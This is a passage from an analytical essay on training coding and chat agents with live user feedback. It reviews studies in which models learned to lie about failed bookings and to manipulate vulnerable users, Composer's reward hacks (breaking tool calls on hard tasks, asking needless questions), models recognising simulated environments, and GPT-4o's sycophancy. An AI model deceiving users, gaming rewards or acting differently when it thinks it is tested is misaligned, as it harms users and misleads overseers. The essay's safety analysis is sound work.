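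The optimum can be objectionable too. Perdomo and colleagues also describe a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose its chance of landing heads is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But a forecast of 83.3% has the lowest average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time. The exaggerated forecast reduces the error by making the coin more predictable. Similarly, a model scored on a person's reactions could score better by making that person easier to satisfy.

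Reinforcement learning on live sessions has some of both problems. The policy-gradient rule includes the agent's effect on the user within a session, so it can reward influence directly, as with the optimal forecast. It leaves out slower effects, such as when users gradually stop checking the agent's work, but those effects still change the data for the next round of training.

The theorems don't apply directly to language models, whose losses are not strongly convex. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the three assumptions fails. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds that retraining may reach different stable points depending on where it starts. The framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whereas real users learn from their experience with a product. The mathematics therefore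 means that a company can't take steady improvement on fresh data, or the end of improvement, as evidence that the agent is good, but it doesn't predict that a live loop will go wrong.

### Incentives that a training method hides

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study a slower effect, in which an algorithm's behaviour changes its own inputs. For example, a news site's recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning what readers like, but also by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Such shift isn't always bad, since a good collision alarm also changes its own data by preventing collisions. It is a problem when the designers wanted better performance but didn't want the algorithm to achieve it by changing its inputs.

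Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. So a system may behave well only because its training method hides an incentive, and changing the method may reveal it.

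The researchers tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. By defecting, the learner gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect. Cooperating would show that it was giving up reward now to improve its later situation. In a real product, improving that situation could mean changing the users.

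With ordinary policy-gradient training, the learner defected as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation often became common, although the reward was the same, because learners that had cooperated earlier were in a better position at selection and so survived. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, failed in three of five runs even without this selection.

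In a simulated news service, the same outer selection made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation so that the recommender could influence readers. Readers always became more interested in a topic after seeing it, and came back more or less often depending on whether they liked the top article. The results also relied on a fairly even mix of readers at the start, and on the audience changing faster than individual tastes. The experiment therefore shows that a training method can find and use influence over people, but does not measure how much influence a real product has.

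When a company compares checkpoints and keeps the one with the best user metrics, it adds an outer round of selection to training. Even if the company trains only on single sessions, this selection could favor an agent that makes users more dependent on it, especially if the comparison lasts for weeks and measures how many users return. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the simple tests but poorly in the news service.

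### Four settings with simulated users

Neither of these theories involves a language model. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment that does. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the experiment's settings.

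They trained it with an iterated version of KTO, the method for learning from single ratings. In each round, the current model held conversations with simulated users, and a language model playing the user rated its messages from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, updated the model and started the next round. They continued until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations came from 28 sub-environments with about 128,000 different openings, in four settings:

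| Setting | Sub-environments | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | Supporting a user's wish to drink, gamble, steal and so on | To encourage the user |
| Booking assistance | 4 | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To lie about the booking or steer the user away from it |
| Advice on actions | 8 | A harmful choice that the user then enjoyed | To leave out the drawbacks |
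| Political questions | 4 | Agreeing with the user's politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The booking setting is the closest to an agent's work. A user asks for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or tickets to an event. The model calls a booking tool, which returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model told some users that the booking had succeeded. With others, it acted as if it had never called the tool, or questioned whether they should make the trip.

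Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings and grew more extreme as training went on. The method only samples the model's normal answers, with no special way of exploring, so the harmful behaviour must have grown from small variations in answers that were mostly harmless.

The learned behaviour also spread between settings. One model was trained only to give advice on actions, but it consistently lied about bookings when the researchers moved it to the booking setting.

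Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before answering. The model almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. This reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at an answer, but it contains no evidence that training must produce a malicious aim for the model to give harmful advice.

### Singling out the vulnerable

Most people seeking help with an addiction would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging the addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users in the therapy setting into a vulnerable group, which rated harmful encouragement highly, and a group that did not. The model could see notes on each user, which for vulnerable users included traits such as being gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

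When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model still learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. That combination earns the most reward. It is also hard to detect, because even if the model harmed every vulnerable user, 98% of its conversations would look fine. On standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), the model scored about the same as before training.

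The notes made vulnerable users easy to recognise, so the researchers tried subtler differences in a population split evenly between vulnerable users and others. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to treat people who liked red as vulnerable. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. The 20% figure suggests that an agent that learns to exploit some users will also harm people who resemble them.

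### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm, first by mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a company relying on those tests could have concluded the remedy had worked.

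Filtering worked better. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and removed harmful ones from training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the removed conversations as bad examples. Each version often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to divert users from booking. The filter often missed this, even though it was given every tool call and told that users could not see them and that hiding an error was deceptive. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

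This complicates Jin and colleagues' encouraging result with filtering, which came from a fixed set of rewritten answers. In a loop, the model produces new conversations after every update, and any behaviour that pleases users and passes the filter becomes more common.

### Objections to the experiment

The most serious weakness is that no real person took part. Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated the users in three settings and GPT-4o-mini in the fourth. Zhou and colleagues found a gap between simulated users and real ones, so the simulated users may be much easier to manipulate. Williams and colleagues say that repeated training on real users would have been very costly, and possibly unethical in settings like these.

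They also accept that parts of the design are unrealistic. The booking tool consistently fails, and users who make a harmful choice go on to have a good experience. They reply that they wanted to find out whether such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does. They add that the simulation has to be right about only a small minority of users, since the model can learn to single them out. This is a good answer, but it assumes that a model can detect which real users are vulnerable, and that those users give enough ratings to affect training.

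The models' size is a weaker objection, because the same behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. All three are small by current standards, though, and it isn't clear what a much stronger model would do. It would have fewer failures to hide, but it would also be better at judging what a particular user will believe. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, but their own attempts to train over conversations of up to ten turns were unstable and did not make the models significantly more harmful than training over one or two turns.

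Later simulations mostly found effects in the same direction, but their size varied. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social-media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports a much smaller change. When biased users made up 10% of the population, KTO training produced a deception rate of 31.10%, compared with 27.93% without them. This average could miss behaviour aimed at a few users, but the small change could equally mean that small groups usually have little effect.

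### What real people reward

No one appears to have published a repeat of the Williams and Carroll experiment with real users in a continuing loop, but there is evidence from real people for separate parts of the argument.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a model on people's judgements. The training made people more likely to approve of the answers, but did not necessarily make the answers more correct. On question answering, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% with one reward and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a more general one. They also became worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, the failure that would matter most in a coding agent, with their error rate rising from 31.3% to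 45.7%.

These people were evaluators with no work of their own at stake. A developer who needs the export to run may check it more carefully. But as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the evaluator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general. It has much more information about a user, including the conversation and perhaps the user's history.

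Han and colleagues used heart reactions from real users to train a 70-billion-parameter Meta chatbot. The model that predicted hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely reward a refusal, and it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Both versions of the chatbot trained on its predictions said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

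So the model did learn to earn reward without helping the user. The behaviour was shallow and fairly easy to notice, and Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking in the version with the smaller weight on hearts. They report nothing like the targeted manipulation in the simulations. But the separate rewards for helpfulness and safety may have helped prevent such manipulation, and the researchers did not repeatedly release and retrain the model. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that commercial training on user feedback can produce worse behaviour than repeated farewells.

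The simulations also depend on the premise that some real users reward responses that are bad for them. The best evidence for this comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average.

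This finding has limits. Ratings were below average when the conversation indicated that a user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, so people do sometimes notice and object. But users who adopted false beliefs mostly went on believing them, so their feedback can't reveal the harm. The ratings also come only from users who chose to give them, and a link between harm and approval doesn't prove that training on approval would increase the harm. However, Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model, which predicts the response people would prefer, did not reliably discourage harmful responses, even though it was trained to promote honesty and harmlessness.

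The most common severe problem, a serious potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, far below the 2% of users who were vulnerable in the simulation. The danger varies greatly by topic. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. This suggests coding agents have fewer opportunities for personal manipulation than chatbots. However, the measure was not designed to detect code that only looks correct, and a developer fooled by such code will rate it highly.

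## The case for a restricted loop

Recorded sessions show both the work (the request, the files, the tools and the errors that came back) and how a person reacted to it. Most of the dangers in the case against live training come from using those reactions as the reward. Someone who favours a restricted loop would have companies recreate the work as closely as possible, base the reward on something other than customer approval, and use real reactions only for testing or only from volunteers.

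How much an agent would lose under these limits depends largely on how well simulated environments imitate live use. Cursor, for example, trains Composer in simulated environments before the live loop begins.

### Cursor's copy of its own product

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's research team reproduces a real session. Each task runs on its own virtual machine, which can hold a full development environment with a browser and a desktop. The agent has much the same tools as in the released editor, so it can edit files, run commands, and search the code and the web. Some tools, such as searching code by meaning, need Cursor's servers, so the team runs a separate copy of them for training.

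The team chose tasks to match the most common uses of Cursor. The agent's reward depends on whether the code is correct, concise and in line with good engineering practice, and doesn't require a customer's approval. The team can also save a machine's state partway through a task and resume from there, which is impossible with a real developer.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cassano says Cursor doesn't buy environments from outside suppliers, because GitHub already has a vast number of software projects. A model can turn a project into a working environment by installing whatever the project needs to run. This is harder when a task depends on other running services. For example, an agent can't test a change to a database's structure unless the database is running too. Coding probably suits this approach unusually well, since few companies publish their booking or payroll systems for others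 to copy.

Cursor's team also has to write rules for things that live users would otherwise show it, such as how long they are willing to wait. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for effort:

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns that the agent used, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With $k=1$ and $q=2$, values chosen here for illustration, the penalty is $x/(1+x)$. Raising the effort from 1 unit to 2 then adds about 0.17 to the penalty, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds less than 0.01. The model learns to finish easy requests quickly but can still work longer on hard ones. The formula is a sensible guess about users' patience that can only be tested with users.

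Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, compared with 44.2 for Composer 1.5 and 36.0 for Kimi K2.5, the model it started from. Neither training phase in the technical report uses customers' reactions as a reward, which is good evidence that a company can greatly improve a commercial agent without using them that way. However, Cursor designed both the training and the benchmark, and runs them on the same infrastructure. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public benchmark, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor tested it, but 73.0 according to its developer. Some of the gain on CursorBench may therefore come from learning to use Cursor's tools, although Cursor's customers would benefit from that too.

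### When a model recognises the copy

Cassano says that models sometimes notice a fake environment and act differently. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on copies. He gives it as a reason to make the copies as realistic as possible, and Cursor's engineers have worked hard at this. For example, they filter all internet traffic from the training machines without using the usual proxy settings, which would look out of place on an ordinary computer.

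Other differences are deliberate. Cursor's research team sometimes makes the training tools stricter about badly formed commands, so that the model learns to be precise, and removes some tools to make the model easier to steer. Each difference could help a model tell training from real use.

Cassano doesn't say how often this happens, and an interview remark is weak evidence of how large the problem is. But even occasional recognition of a simulation would matter, because companies also test their agents in simulated environments. A model that behaved well only there could pass the tests and still treat customers badly. The direct way to check is to examine real sessions, so companies have a reason to keep recording some live use even if they don't train on any of it.

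A model can also game a reward in simulation without detecting that the environment is simulated. During training, Composer began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the terminal. The team watched for such habits and added rewards to correct them. In a simulated environment, engineers can do this before customers encounter the problem.

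### Simulated users can be misled too

A copied computer still needs a user to make requests and answer questions. Language models can play this user, but Zhou and colleagues found that they are too cooperative and give all their details at the start. If the simulated developer always says which export is broken and which row is missing, the agent has little reason to learn to ask.

The damage is greater if the simulated user also sets the reward. Williams and colleagues' agents learned to lie about bookings with only simulated users. Replacing customers with language models protects people during training, but not the customers who later use the agent. A safer design would let the simulated user supply requests and clarifications while something the agent can't persuade, such as a hidden test, supplies the reward. That works for the export bug, where a program can check whether the last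 row is there, but less well for deciding whether an explanation was clear.

### Real tools without customers' verdicts

A company can also avoid some errors of simulation by training in the program that customers use, without involving the customers. Zhan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KAT-Coder Technical Report*, took a step in this direction at the Chinese company Kuaishou. They connected early versions of their coding model, KAT-Coder, to four working coding tools (Claude Code, Cline, Roo Code and CodeFlicker) and collected the sessions as examples for the model to imitate. They mention exchanges between people and agents in these sessions but do not say whether the people were staff, contractors or ordinary users.

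The sessions were more varied than those from research software, and much messier. Agents had dozens of tools, including debuggers and package managers, and often made mistaken or redundant calls. The software running the agents also shortened long conversations to save space, or switched between planning and coding, so later steps no longer followed directly from earlier ones. Imitating these sessions directly made training unstable.

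Zhan and colleagues excluded failed tool calls in the logs from the training target but kept them in the text the model reads, so the model could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them. They also cut each session wherever the tool had shortened the conversation or changed mode, and trained on each coherent piece separately.

The first remedy depends on an error message, so it would miss the skipped test in the export session. OpenClaw-RL's judge would probably miss it too. KAT-Coder later scored 73.4 on SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, against 72.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet, but that score reflects four stages of training and doesn't measure how much these sessions helped.

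Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) went further in *Train What You Deploy* with KCoder, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. They object to two common shortcuts. Some trainers write a simplified version of the agent and train the model in it, although no customer will use that version. Others run the real program and reconstruct the training data from its logs. The reconstructed text may not match the text the model received, and the logs mix the model's work on the task with background jobs, such as summarising old messages or updating a memory.

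Li and colleagues instead run the released program and connect it to the model in training. Their system answers each of the program's requests and records the exact tokens and probabilities as it does so. A training mode turns off the background jobs, and the trainers use only text that they can trace to the model's own output.

Training only on traceable text seems to matter a great deal. One check compared the update from traceable text alone with the update from the full responses, and found a cosine similarity of 0.076, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The unfiltered update was also 2.78 times as large. This is a single measurement, but it suggests that a company training on ordinary logs of its customers' sessions could push its model in a largely irrelevant direction.

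The reward comes from a test that the agent never sees. After the agent stops, the system copies the test into the virtual machine, runs it and deletes it. An agent would therefore gain nothing by skipping a visible test. These rewards also need checking. When Li and colleagues examined 14,601 tasks, they found that 6.9% were unusable, mostly because the tasks failed their own starting check.

In their headline result, models trained with a new update rule solved 37 of 100 test tasks at 5 billion parameters and 44 at 10 billion, compared with 34 and 41 under a standard rule. All four models trained through the released agent, so the experiment can't show whether that is better than training in a simplified copy. The differences are also only three tasks each, from one run per model and rule.

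Although the agent trains in the real KCoder program, the setup differs from the product customers use. KCoder normally has a permission system, but in training it runs in its most permissive mode, without approval prompts. For safety, Li and colleagues rely on isolated virtual machines and limits on time and turns. The agent therefore gets no practice in waiting for a person to approve a risky command, or in coping with a refusal. It also trains without KCoder's automatic summaries, which customers may depend on in long sessions. Cursor, by contrast, has Composer 2 summarize its own work during training. The final reward also applies to these summaries, so the model becomes less likely to write ones that lose important information.

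### Using records only for testing

CursorBench shows another way to learn from real work. It tests models on tasks taken from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for two versions of SWE-bench. Yet its description has only 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for public benchmarks.

In one task, an engineer complains that a program reports failure after three attempts even though the second and third succeeded. The agent has to read the code alongside logs full of unrelated warnings. The cause is a bug in a separate tool that converts the code before it runs. The bug leaves an old error in place between attempts. A benchmark writer would be unlikely to invent this problem. Cursor's research team also has separate tests for ambiguous requests, questions where the agent shouldn't edit anything, and users who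 interrupt it halfway through.

Using a measure only to test agents, not to train them, limits how far its flaws can shape them. If a company trains 16 candidates and uses a test only to pick one, the choice conveys at most four bits of information, because $\log_2 16=4$. A million sessions, each labeled good or bad, can convey up to a million bits. An agent can learn a detailed way of pleasing people from that many labels, but not from one such choice.

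For the same reason, the company learns much less. If a test reveals a bad habit, such as skipping failing tests, somebody would have to build training tasks in which the habit fails. That is slower than training on a user's objection directly, but it lets an engineer decide whether the user was right. The limit also weakens if engineers keep revising the model until its score rises, because the test gradually becomes a target. Krueger and colleagues' experiments showed that even an outer round of selection can favour behaviour that the designers didn't want. Cursor regularly replaces its test tasks, mainly to keep up with how developers use the product, and this should also make them harder to overfit.

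### Employees, testers and partners

A company that wants people's behaviour in its training data can start with its own staff. Meta tried this in 2026 with its Model Capability Initiative, which recorded employees' keystrokes and mouse movements. The company argued that agents needed real examples of how people use computers (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). An internal announcement said Meta's models still handled some things poorly, such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

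Such recordings are useful for imitation but a poor substitute for live use. They show a person choosing correctly from a menu, but not what the agent would have done wrong or how the person would have corrected it. Employees of a technology company may also use computers differently from its customers.

Employees at first could not opt out, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared they were helping to build their own replacements. More than 1,800 signed a petition to end the programme. In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also request a permanent exclusion, though Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, doubted that Meta would grant every request.

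Later that month, Meta suspended the programme after sensitive data from it became visible across the company, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. Meta says participation will be optional if the programme returns. It has not said whether it ever trained a model on the data, so the episode doesn't show how useful the recordings were.

The original arrangement was hardly consensual, since nobody could refuse. The later concessions helped only a little. Employees can pause recording before opening a bank statement, but not before an unexpected private message arrives from a colleague, who may not want to be recorded either. Employees who ask for an exclusion also reveal to their employer that they object to its project. Even a voluntary programme would put some pressure on people whose managers wanted them to join.

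Meta's employees at least forced a retreat, but other workers may have less chance of doing so. In *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026), Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, says that workers with the least power are often the first to face intrusive data collection. She is talking about workplace monitoring in general, but the same could easily happen with recordings for AI training, for example in a call centre.

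Paid testers are in a somewhat better position, because they take the job knowing they will be recorded. But like paid annotators, they often work on problems that aren't their own.

Partner programmes still train agents on real work. A software company could let an agent's developer train on its engineers' sessions in return for a model that knows the company's code better. The two companies can negotiate what to record and when to delete it, and the partner has a reason to report bad work. But their contract doesn't establish that each engineer agreed, so these programmes have the same problem with employee consent unless individuals can decline. Individual volunteers, like the open-source developers in the SWE-chat dataset, avoid this problem, though they are often enthusiasts who work in public.

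Rewarding an agent for volunteers' approval can still favour misleading reports, but the company can tell volunteers what to look for, ask them to check the work, and compare their ratings with the facts afterwards. For example, it could ask 50 testers to run the export themselves before rating the agent, but it could hardly require every customer to do that.

### Training without the live web

Another reason for companies to rely on copies is that an agent in training can harm outsiders. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the models now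 use a stored version of the web. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), the company cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

This is stricter than Cursor's approach with Composer 2, whose training machines could reach the internet through a filter. It also makes the copy less complete. A stored page can show what a shop sold last month, but unless someone has rebuilt the shop's software, an agent can't put an item in the basket and find that the card payment fails.

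This probably makes customers' records more valuable for training agents that use websites, though OpenAI hasn't said so. A released agent still works on the live web, and its records show how current sites respond to logins, forms and purchases. OpenAI can train on those records inside a sealed system because the agent has already contacted the website. The company already uses some customer data in training. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* lists data from users among the sources for GPT-5.6, but doesn't describe what kind of data it was or how OpenAI used it.

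The increase in value has limits. A recorded website, like a recorded user, can't respond to anything the earlier agent didn't do. A company can also refresh its stored pages with ordinary software, build working replicas of common sites, or pay testers to use the live ones. The increase is probably smaller for coding agents, because most of what they need is already on the virtual machine.

The records might be most useful for repairing the copies. If customers' sessions show that a payment form now rejects a certain date format, engineers can add that behaviour to the copy and let the agent practise on it thousands of times. The agent would then learn from what happened in live use, but its reward would depend on whether the payment went through rather than on a customer's approval.

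## Does live use expose an agent that games its reward?

Reward hacking means earning a higher reward without doing what the reward is meant to measure. A coding agent might, for example, split its code into needlessly small functions to score well on a measure of complexity. Jackson and colleagues accept that this is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, because the agent can exploit a mistake anywhere between the user's screen and the final score. But they think a live agent is less likely to get away with it. An agent that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and are less forgiving. Jackson and colleagues therefore see each attempted hack as a "bug report" that helps Cursor improve its training.

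Critics reply that users report only the problems they notice and care about. A developer will soon complain if an agent stops editing files, but may not if it skips a test without saying so.

The argument from bug reports also depends on a large assumption, that the reward captures what users want. Jackson and colleagues are right that raising such a reward must produce a better model, but reward hacking happens only where the reward fails to capture what users want. To discover such a failure, Cursor needs some sign of trouble that isn't part of the reward. Once complaints lower the reward, training makes them rarer, which it can do by removing their cause or by hiding it.

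### Composer's broken tool calls

Some of Composer's tool calls are malformed, so the tool can't run. Cursor at first discarded examples with these calls from training. Composer therefore learned to avoid negative rewards by making a broken call whenever it was likely to fail at a task.

For example, suppose a success scores +1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded session scores 0. If an agent has a chance $p$ of success, its expected score from trying is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$. At $p=0.3$ that is −0.4, so the agent does better by breaking the call and scoring 0. The same is true whenever $p$ is below 0.5.

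The company's figures could improve while this happens. Suppose the agent gets 100 requests, half easy and half hard, and would complete 80% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. If it tries them all, users get 55 finished tasks and the average reward is 0.1. If it breaks the call on every hard request, users get only 40 finished tasks, but the 50 sessions left in the training data have a success rate of 80% and an average reward of 0.6.

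Under the policy-gradient rule, the problem can also spread to easier tasks. A discarded session adds nothing to the update, which has the same effect as a reward equal to the baseline $b$. The agent therefore gains by breaking the call whenever $2p-1$ is below $b$. If the trainer uses the average reward of the remaining sessions as the baseline, $b$ starts at 0.1 and the agent gives up on tasks with less than a 55% chance of success. Once those tasks have dropped out of the average, $b$ rises to 0.6 and the threshold to 80%, so the agent starts to abandon tasks that it would usually complete. A separate baseline for each request would largely prevent this. Cursor hasn't published which kind of baseline it uses.

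Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, trying the task is better than breaking the call for any $p$ above zero. But this removes only one way to avoid a difficult task, and any other action that avoids a score would work just as well.

### Questions in place of edits

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. In the invented scoring above, a question scores 0, which is better than the average score of an edit with less than a 50% chance of success.

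This is harder to correct because asking is often the right thing to do. Suppose a vague request gives the agent a 40% chance of a good edit, and asking one question raises it to 70%. The expected reward from the edit rises from −0.2 to 0.4, and the user is better off too. A second question that raises the chance to 72% adds only 0.04 and probably isn't worth the interruption. A penalty of 0.1 per question would make the agent ask the first and skip the second.

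Jackson and colleagues explain that, because of a quirk in the formula for Cursor's reward, the incentive to ask never reversed and, left unchecked, it made editing rates fall steeply. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour, but it hasn't published the new formula.

Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring for the discovery of the second hack and mention no user complaints about either one, although both made the agent less useful in ways that users could see. Monitoring also works in simulation, where Cursor's researchers used it to catch Composer writing its reasoning in code comments. Engineers can catch a hack that changes something they already count, such as the share of responses that contain an edit. But an agent that starts to exaggerate its success might change none of those counts except the number of commits, which would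 rise.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a reward hack that pleased users comes from a chatbot. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the April update. The company trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including signals for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI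 believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in how rewards are weighted can make an agent much more flattering. Suppose the main reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.2, while users' ratings favour the flattering one by 0.5. If ratings make up 25% of the total, the candid answer's weighted advantage is 0.15 and the flattering answer's is 0.125, so the candid answer scores higher overall. At 30%, the candid answer's advantage falls to 0.14 and the flattering answer's rises to 0.15, so further training makes flattery steadily more common. OpenAI hasn't published its actual reward weights.

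The update went through the usual review before release. Results from OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the offline tests required for a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, while some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions, despite the testers' concerns. It later called this the wrong decision.

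*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that OpenAI made many candidate versions, and that one, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Their account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

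Users complained as soon as everyone had the update. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the model. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

This partly supports Cursor's view, because within two days real users exposed a fault that the company's tests had missed. But they exposed it through public complaints, mostly from the most vocal users, after the reactions measured in the A/B test had favoured HH. An automatic loop that released whichever checkpoint had the best ratings and return rates would probably have kept HH.

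Users were also much slower to expose milder flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that had been in use for about a month without a similar outcry. Sam Altman, the chief executive, also counted GG among the updates that were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because an older version would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding.

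Some of the earliest warnings had come as praise. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but the company was not then searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show that people can value a conversation highly while it is harming them, but they can't all be blamed on HH, which was fully available for only a few days, or on training with thumbs-up ratings.

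### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider an early trial phase for volunteers. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

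OpenAI had reduced sycophancy in its models by August 2025. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On an offline test where lower is better, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Experts interviewed earlier by Fortune (2025) had thought there would be no easy fix without substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

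These are large improvements, and the second result comes from a random sample of real responses. But using the score as a reward also makes it less useful as a warning. If OpenAI grades real responses much as it grades those in training, a model that learns to flatter in ways the grader misses will score well in both settings, and only a different kind of test would find the remaining flattery.

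OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update on 3 October, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year, so the company was still trying to improve a measure that HH had done well on.

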